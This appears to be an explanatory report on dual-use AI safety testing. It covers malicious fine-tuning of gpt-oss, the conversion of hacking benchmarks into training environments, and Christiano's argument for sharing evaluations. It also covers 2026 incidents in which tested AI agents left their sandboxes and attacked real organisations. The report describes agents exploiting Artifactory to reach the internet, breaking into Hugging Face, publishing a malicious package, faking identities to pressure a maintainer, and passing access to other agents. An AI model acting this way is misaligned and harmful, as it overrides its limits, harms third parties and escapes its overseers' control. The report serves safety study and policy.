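The legal dispute concerned the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty lets countries keep dangerous agents in quantities justified by protective purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery devices designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no explicit exception for defence. US officials argued that all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that any country could describe a bomb as research, and that the United States had not declared the projects in the treaty's annual exchange of information. If another country had secretly tested such a bomb, US analysts would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

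The argument returned in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was planning a centre to study biological threats, including ones that nobody had yet made. Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control scholar, argued in *Arms Control Today* that attackers could choose from so many possible modifications that defenders were unlikely to guess the right one. Each new agent could also be stolen, and the secrecy could lead other countries to start similar work. James Petro and Seth Carus defended such research in 2005, arguing that without experiments a government has to guess which threats are real when it plans its defences.

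Each side had a point about a different kind of project. Jefferson concerned a strain that someone had already made, so the work would have given that potential adversary nothing new, and the answer could have led directly to a better vaccine. When researchers invent a new agent, there may be no adversary who has it, and a defence against it is useful only if someone later makes the same thing. The FBI concluded that Ivins, an Army vaccine researcher, sent the anthrax letters in the weeks after the newspaper's report, which suggests that employees as well as outside thieves can be a danger in either kind of project.

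Bacchus resembles the Nth Country Experiment, since it tested what people could do with things anyone could buy. It went further because the team built the plant, gaining practical experience as well as a plan. Outsiders learned that such a plant could be built but not how, which probably gave would-be attackers very little help.

Urbina and Ekins's software proposed both known and new agents. The VX proposal was enough evidence for their warning, and it gave an attacker nothing new because the molecule was already in the public record. The new molecules made the result more alarming, but they were also the only part of the output the company had a strong reason to keep secret.

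## Models trained to be dangerous and tests reused for training

Urbina and Ekins reversed a model's scoring and got a list of molecules, which they could keep to themselves. When a safety team trains a language model to be dangerous, the know-how is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights gets a model that can use that know-how to answer questions and run commands.

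### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as harmful as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model from how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the model as released, while a determined attacker will download it and train it further.

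The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. To teach it to spot mistakes, they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet. For hacking, they used 264 public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string called the flag.

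Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help creating a known threat.

The training made a large difference on one biology test, a set of free-response questions about the stages of creating a threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by very little.

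The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed the poor results more to general weaknesses than to a lack of hacking knowledge. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches.

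They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that, even after this training, the model did not reach High capability in either field.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models. They may also have underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, because their training data was small and included no real zero-days, and their scaffolds were simple. They also warned that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a big step, which is the same problem that the ten teams example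 showed for research results.

The finding about hacking is also out of date. In 2026 UK AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In *CyberDualEval*, three open-weight models produced working results for 59% to 64% of the checkable risky requests. Someone who repeated OpenAI's experiment on one of these models would start with a model that is much better at hacking.

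### What a thief would gain from the weights

OpenAI did not release the retrained weights and described the training only in general terms. Attackers learned little from the description, because other researchers had already published many ways to remove a model's refusals, and people had posted "uncensored" versions of several open models.

The weights are more valuable than the description because a thief can use them immediately, without having to collect the data, pay for the computing or repeat the trial and error. Barnett and Thiergart's warning about theft applies especially here because the safety team has deliberately made this model more dangerous than the one on sale.

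How much the thief gains still depends on what is available without stealing. Once gpt-oss was public, anyone could download it and train away its refusals. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to that training and to the browser, and the version trained for hacking was hardly better than the original. A stolen copy would therefore have saved the thief some work and money but provided little they couldn't have got otherwise.

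A thief gains much more from stealing a modified model when the original is closed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss's biology capabilities with those of a version of o3 that had no refusals. Anyone who stole that version would have gained the underlying model as well as the changes, and OpenAI could not have switched off the copy the way it could close a criminal's account.

A worst-case test creates the most danger when the retrained model turns out to be very capable, because the developer then has the kind of model it was worried about, and someone could steal it. A weak model is reassuring and leaves little worth stealing. The developer can, however, delete the weights and keep the scores, whereas a person can't deliberately forget a dangerous skill.

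The training data may be worth protecting for longer than the model's weights. Stolen weights become less useful as better models appear, but someone with the questions, worked examples and scoring software could use them to train the next model.

### How a hacking test becomes a training environment

Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss, improves a model by letting it try tasks and rewarding success. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) lists what this requires: a task, a place to act and a reward. A hacking test with automatic scoring already has all three. The challenge is the task, a sealed-off computer is the place to act, and finding the flag earns the reward.

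A developer can turn the test into training with few extra steps. The model attempts each challenge many times, and the scoring software marks every attempt. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely, and repeats the process. A simpler version keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. No human has to judge the attempts, so the main limits are computing power and the supply of challenges. An essay question about hacking is much harder to use this way, because someone has to mark the answers.

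Wallace and colleagues describe one case of tests being reused for training. Their 264 challenges came from public competitions, and OpenAI had sorted most of them by difficulty for its own safety tests. It trained on the easier ones and kept the professional ones for the final test. The biology training included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public benchmark by Li and colleagues. OpenAI used these materials in a safety study, but anyone else could train on them too.

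In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) used software to set up 658 challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. An expert can take an hour to set up one challenge, or about 16 working weeks for all 658. The software took half a second per challenge on average, and 98% of the setups worked reliably.

Two existing models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges. Many attempts stalled, so Zhuo and colleagues gave the models hints from solutions that human players had posted online, with the flags removed. They found hints for only 150 challenges, but the hints raised success rates on those challenges by up to 64%. The models eventually solved 274 challenges. Zhuo and colleagues kept 486 successful attempts and trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 to imitate them.

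The training improved scores on three other hacking tests by up to 9.9 percentage points. The largest trained model solved 31.9% of the challenges on its first attempt, about as many as DeepSeek-V3. Attackers could already download DeepSeek-V3, which limits how much the trained model added to their abilities. They gained a smaller model that was cheaper to run and a method that might work on stronger models.

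The method may not work well on strong models. OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on successful attempts by another model and saw no improvement. The gpt-oss models had already been trained extensively as agents, so they may have had little left to learn from a few hundred challenges. If so, public challenges mostly help weaker models catch up. Two experiments with different models and data can't settle this, and a much larger collection of challenges might give a different result.

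A model can also get a flag without breaking in. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Depending on the test, only 62% to 87% of the flags came from an attack that they could confirm from the records. In the rest, the model had, for example, read a flag left in plain view, remembered it or worked it out without a visible attack. Zhuo and colleagues' method checks only the flag, so some of their examples may have taught the model to look for shortcuts instead of breaking in.

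Closing those shortcuts makes a test more accurate, but also makes it a better training environment. *Signed RL Environments* proposes releasing each task only after two honest solutions have scored 1 and a set of scripted cheats has scored 0. A safety team would learn more about what a model can do from a hacking test that passes this check, and an attacker using the test would waste less training on tricks that don't work outside it.

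*CyberDualEval* shows how a test could be reused for training. Its public code covers 430 tasks, most of them based on real software flaws. For 86 exploits, its scoring software can run the model's submission against a fresh copy of the target. The flaws come from existing public collections, so the new material is mainly the scoring and a common format. An AI developer could build both without help, but a small group would save a lot of work by reusing them.

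Model developers are probably more likely than criminals to train on such a test, because criminals seldom train models. An open-weight developer might use it to improve a model's general ability as an agent and then release the weights. Everyone who downloads the model, including attackers, would get some of the benefit. A marker string in the files can help developers avoid training on a test by accident, but it can't stop anyone from doing so deliberately.

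Test files can also help a model that hasn't been trained on them. *CyberDualEval* reports an experiment that gave two models a working proof-of-concept exploit and asked them to build a full exploit. On the 27 tasks with the most dangerous examples, which already did the damage or nearly did, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 with the code and 15 without it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26 and 21. This comes close to measuring how much a leaked answer key would add to what a model can already do. Both models could do more than half of the tasks without the code.

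### How much elicitation adds

Safety teams also develop better ways to use a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put the benefits of such techniques on a common scale. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing C, and a technique then raises its score. If they would have needed an amount C′ to reach the same score by training alone, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is

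C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that task as much as five times the training would. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from results in other researchers' papers. Most were above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use a web browser | More than 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
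| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that divides up tasks and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The low costs matter as much as the gains, because far more groups can afford to improve a leading model than to build one. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000. They suggest developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

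These figures are a rough guide at best. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and a large gain on maths questions is not evidence of a similar gain in hacking. Developers now also build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an outsider who adds them again will get much smaller gains than those in the table.

In the more recent *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the testing company Irregular let models work for much longer than usual on hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) allowed models to solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the limit improved the success rate by roughly the same amount. An average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10. An attacker with patience and a modest budget can get this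 kind of gain without a safety team's know-how.

### Christiano's case for sharing

If publishing an evaluation also spreads small improvements in how to build agents, a safety team has to decide whether the information is worth it. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that it usually is. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group he had helped to start. It covers test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. The argument has five main steps:

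1. People handle AI risks better when they know what models can do. Developers who underestimate a model protect it too little, and governments respond mainly to demonstrated abilities. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.
2. The information mostly reaches people who lack it. Those working with models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, and those racing to build them are already going about as fast as they can.
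3. Progress made now partly replaces later progress. If agents are weak only because few people have worked on them, someone will soon find the easy improvements anyway, perhaps at a more dangerous time.
4. Agents built from language models are a relatively safe kind of AI. They work in steps that people can read, and a better agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model inside it.
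5. The benefits of sharing are therefore larger than the cost of speeding up AI. Christiano's "wild guess" was 5 to 10 times larger.

The third step has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now gives back g days later, and that each later day is worth v times as much as a day now. The net value is

gv − 1

Christiano guessed that g was about 0.5 and v about 2, so the gain and the loss cancel out. He thought values of g from 0 to 0.9 were plausible, which give results from a loss of 1 day to a gain of 0.8 days. This explains why he was undecided about whether speeding up agents was good in itself, but still thought any harm from it was small compared with the benefit of better information.

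Some people in the AI safety community feared that any such publication would attract more investment and leave less time to prepare. Christiano agreed that this was a real downside but thought many other things affected the pace of AI more, such as the supply of chips and researchers. Another possible objection is that a small group should not take such a risk on everyone's behalf. He replied that most safety researchers seemed to support sharing, and that secrecy could also lead to disaster, so neither choice was a safe default.

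Christiano says little about misuse in this argument. He was mostly concerned with AI systems taking control from people, and for that risk the important readers are developers and governments. When the published agent is good at breaking into networks, attackers are readers too. The harm they do with it is a further downside that neither g nor v includes.

Evaluators can also often share less than he proposed. ARC Evals itself published an account of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude that August without the transcripts or the details of its agents, though Christiano wanted it to become more open eventually. Governments could learn most of what they needed from that account, as they could from Fang and colleagues' study without its prompt.

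### The argument after Zero Energy

Results UK AISI published in December 2026 support Christiano's first step. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and, unlike earlier ranges, no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

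| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, but UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, the models had improved very quickly. In April, UK AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, its smaller and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. If the result surprised the people who built the range, organisations that defend real networks probably needed to know about it.

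Other parts of Christiano's argument apply less well now. In 2023 few people were working seriously on agents, so there were plenty of easy improvements to use up early. By 2026 both AI developers and attackers were investing in agents, so g is probably smaller. The dangerous period that Christiano expected later may have begun, in which case v is closer to 1. If v is exactly 1, speeding up agents is a net loss for any g below 1. A day next year could still be worth more than a day now if much more dangerous systems are coming, but the case for speeding up agents is weaker than it was.

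The claim that agents are relatively safe has also weakened. Christiano expected agents to become about as useful as people before they seriously exploited flaws in how their work was scored. *Signed RL Environments* cites several tests in which leading agents exploited such flaws when they could, and in 2026 some agents acted on real systems outside their tests.

The allowance for small design improvements depends on whether hand-built scaffolds still matter. If they don't, publishing one gives attackers little. Zero Energy suggests that the best models need hand-built scaffolds less. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Much of a scaffold's value used to come from a person doing that work in advance. But the models still needed software to run their commands, and the success rates don't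 show how much that software contributed. In its study of token limits, UK AISI said it couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 140 challenges remained unsolved. A good scaffold might help with some of them.

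Scaffolds probably matter most for weaker models, including the open-weight models available to attackers. Booz Allen's test suggested this when a cheap model closed the gap with Mythos. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that UK AISI had not tuned open-weight models for its ranges, so the institute's results may slightly understate what they can do. A run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 140 such runs for the median price of one GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy, so a published scaffold that made even a few of them succeed could be worth a lot.

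## The 2026 safety tests that reached real systems

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. This is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In 2026, models from four developers reached real organisations' computers during hacking tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. In other tests, a contractor had mistakenly left internet connections open, or UK AISI had deliberately provided internet access.

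### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it in an environment with no direct internet access, where the models got software packages through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet from 8 July. They then looked for answers on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the site, using login keys left exposed online and flaws in the site's own systems.

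In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several parts. They downloaded four private code repositories and took private files belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

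OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. The agents left each other notes on the package server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog the next day, blocked that route and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

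### The environments run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, all three in environments run by the testing firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they did not have to break out of anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

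Other developers had used Irregular. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) includes Meta's description of a similar case. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

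| Developer | Model | What it did on real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database |
| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
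| OpenAI | Not named | Exploited a basic flaw in a website and used credentials it found |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | Gemini | Entered three companies' systems and stopped each time |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers had invented a company name for one scenario without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site. The attacks were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

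The single scenario to which Irregular traces the problem can't fully explain it. Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the matching name has nothing to do with the malicious package. The incidents all involved an open internet connection.

### UK AISI's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in late July. UK AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

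In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on someone being alert.

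Some prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to solve inside the range. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Whether human attackers learned anything

At least four kinds of material left the tests: newly found flaws, a malicious package, a third party's private files, and published accounts of the attacks. No one has reported a human attacker using any of it. That is only weak evidence that none has, because nobody can see who read a report or copied a public file, and nobody seems to have studied the question.

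The Artifactory flaws are the most likely to have helped attackers. OpenAI had to report them so that JFrog could fix them, and attackers could then study the fixes. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced the first fixes on 27 July. Willison points out that the release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. JFrog's advisories page lists 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August, compared with one in the almost two years before. Not all of the 43 came from OpenAI, but the incident had clearly drawn attention to the product.

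By 1 September, attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Artifactory that JFrog had patched four days earlier. The Stack reports that nobody outside JFrog knows how the flaw was discovered. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't mention it. Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* describes attackers combining the flaw with two older ones. The CVE Program's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026) shows that JFrog reserved a CVE number for one of the older flaws on 23 April, more than two months before OpenAI reported its agents' first flaw.

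There is no evidence that attackers used anything OpenAI's agents found. The incident may still have helped attackers as an attention hazard, by revealing that a widely used product had serious undiscovered flaws. Anyone with a strong model could then have looked for more. It would have been worse for OpenAI to stay silent, because the flaws it knew about would have remained open to anyone else who found them.

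The malicious package was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 had given it the name of a package that a fictional company's instructions told new staff to install. It harmed the people who installed it, but attackers probably learned nothing from it, because the security researcher Alex Birsan had publicised a closely related technique in 2021 and criminals regularly upload malicious packages to PyPI.

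The agents also copied one of the private files, a CyberGym archive, from OpenAI's systems to a public Hugging Face page. The archive was encrypted and split into five parts, so a stranger who found it would have needed the key to read it. The agents were less careful with the results of their break-in, and for a time a public dataset held temporary credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems. Anyone who found them could have used them to get access until they expired, but would not have gained any lasting skill.

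The only confirmed users of this leftover material were other AI agents:

- In UK AISI's test, one agent posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents followed them.
- GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public.
- On 19 July a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control.

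These cases are a reason to take abandoned material seriously. If an agent can find and use a token, so can a criminal with a similar agent. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

The published accounts are the most lasting of the four. OpenAI and Hugging Face described the intrusion step by step, and Willison called Hugging Face's timeline a crash course in modern attack methods. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that other researchers could analyse it. Most of the specific weaknesses were of little use to attackers once the owners had fixed them. The more general lesson is that agents that pool their discoveries can make progress none would make alone, and OpenAI expects attackers to copy this.

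Others probably didn't need OpenAI to suggest having agents share what they find. ARTEX, whose agents also do this, appeared only five days after OpenAI's first disclosure, so it was almost certainly designed before then.

On the evidence so far, the public accounts have helped defenders more than attackers. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion, and both could now repair the damage.

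### One contractor for several developers

Developers hire outside testers because they want independent results and a wider range of tests than they could build themselves. But if they all hire the same firm, one mistake affects all of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that any test environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault and that four developers each need one. With four separate environments, the chance that at least one is faulty is

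1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

and the chance that all four are faulty is one in 160,000. If the developers share one environment, the chance of any fault drops to 5%, but a fault then affects all four. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 in both cases. Sharing therefore makes failures rarer but much larger.

Larger failures are worse if the damage adds up, and here models from different developers attacked the same real website without its owner's consent. The developers also couldn't check their results by comparing them, because similar results could all reflect the same faulty test.

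Someone could also break into a shared contractor and steal attack scenarios written for several developers, and perhaps gain access to their unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Irregular has found no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked its data.

Sharing a specialist firm has advantages too. The firm may make fewer mistakes than four separate teams would, and fewer people handle the dangerous material. It can also pass on warnings quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

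Few organisations can investigate such incidents. METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, has assessed the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI and agreed to investigate Anthropic's. UK AISI also plans to use METR. METR can compare the cases in a way no single developer could, but anything it overlooks is likely to go unnoticed in all three.

### Explanations and criticism

The timing makes it unlikely that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and OpenAI then shut down the research model. According to Willison, Google knew about its incidents in July and said nothing until a newspaper asked in September. Google's reason for staying silent was that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped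 each time it recognised a real company.

A more serious criticism is that the testers should have expected this. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that UK AISI's agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and no safeguards against hacking. UK AISI largely concedes this. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the incidents showed the risk of running unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even for tests.

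The developers stress that their public products have protections the tests lacked. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the incidents happened in tests, where developers deliberately remove such protections.

Developers and critics also disagree about how far the models were at fault. Irregular thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the models properly, but it withdrew that judgement in September.

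By then it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger hints that the internet access was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a better-behaved model would have stopped.

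### Changes to the tests

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the environment where its research models run. It now bars high-risk tests from any direct or indirect route to the internet, and it is extending a system that monitors models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

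Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and set conditions for restarting them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each one.
- Confirm that every challenge has a solution.
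- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the limits.

The prompt's wording matters because a false statement about the environment gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction still applies even if someone misconfigures the network.

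UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitoring that can block actions during a run. Irregular has expanded its manual reviews, is preparing a white paper on safe testing, and plans to recheck invented company names before each test, since someone may register a matching domain after the scenario is written. It maintains that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it and a closed test could underestimate what they can do.

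One of the new precautions also creates offensive know-how. Anthropic asks testers to have the model try, under close supervision, to break out of the test environment before the real test begins. Each success may reveal a new flaw in software that other organisations also use, which the testers must then report but otherwise keep secret. This is still much safer than letting a model discover the flaw unsupervised.

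The precautions also depend on people carrying them out correctly. UK AISI announced its changes in August, four months before it reported the setup error in its Zero Energy test.

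## Rules for handling dangerous test material

Keeping an agent inside its test doesn't protect the questions, answer keys and software left over afterwards. Most measures for protecting that material are voluntary. The few binding rules mainly cover companies that develop the most capable models, so a university group that builds a dangerous hacking test may have almost no legal duties in handling it.

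### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. When they publish a summary, they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal trade secrets.

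California's rule on redaction is more specific. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They can remove details for reasons such as protecting public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that information was removed, and an investigator can later check whether the company had a good reason.

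In the United States, federal guidance on testing is voluntary. The most detailed is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the government's standards agency. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still called the guidance a draft. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, adds ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. But the AI Safety Institute points out that export controls and rules on dangerous biological research can restrict what testers may disclose about biology.

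### Limiting what gets published

A team can avoid writing some dangerous material by testing a harmless task that needs the same skills. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of making a safe biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one. If that is impractical, the team can test single steps, or a different task that experts think needs similar abilities. Results are weaker evidence about the real danger when the substitute task is less like the dangerous one.

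The institute advises red teams to choose proxy tasks that are at least as easy as the real attack. A red team that fails at such a task would probably fail at the real attack too, but failing at a harder task reveals little about its ability to carry out the attack.

The best evidence that harmless proxies work is the close match between scores on WMDP's public and private questions, but WMDP is a written test. Nobody seems to have checked as directly whether success at a harmless laboratory task predicts success at a dangerous one. Developers can also run fewer dangerous studies by comparing models. If one model has been through a laboratory trial and a new model does much worse than it on a troubleshooting quiz, the new model may not need its own trial.

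Proxies are less useful for hacking, because the realistic test is often a working attack on a copy of real software. Teams then have to decide what to leave out of the published account. MLCommons, the industry group behind the jailbreak benchmark, made unusually detailed decisions about this for its October 2026 release:

| Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|
| An overall grade for each model | Each model's results by type of harm and type of attack |
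| Results by type of harm and type of attack, averaged across models | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| The marking rules and the automated marker's error rates | The marker's component models, prompts and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues withheld material because attackers could use the prompts and because developers could train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. In deciding what to withhold, they considered how severe a weakness was, whether it carried over to other models, how widely it could be exploited and whether it could be fixed.

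Maple and colleagues withheld the results for individual models partly because the numbers were too uncertain. The benchmark started from only 24 prompts for each type of harm. If those were a random sample and half the answers were unsafe, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. They plan to publish these results once they can attach proper margins of error, but expect never to publish them for indiscriminate weapons. Child-safety experts told them that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. The right amount of detail can therefore differ even between two equally serious harms, depending on who could use it.

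Redaction can also protect companies more than the public. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the congressional watchdog got usable plans for physical attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, in under 12 hours each. The published summary mentions only "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", so readers don't get a working method. It also calls the chatbots Platforms A to D, which stops customers from finding out which company had which problem but gives the public little protection, because all four failed and an attacker could try each one.

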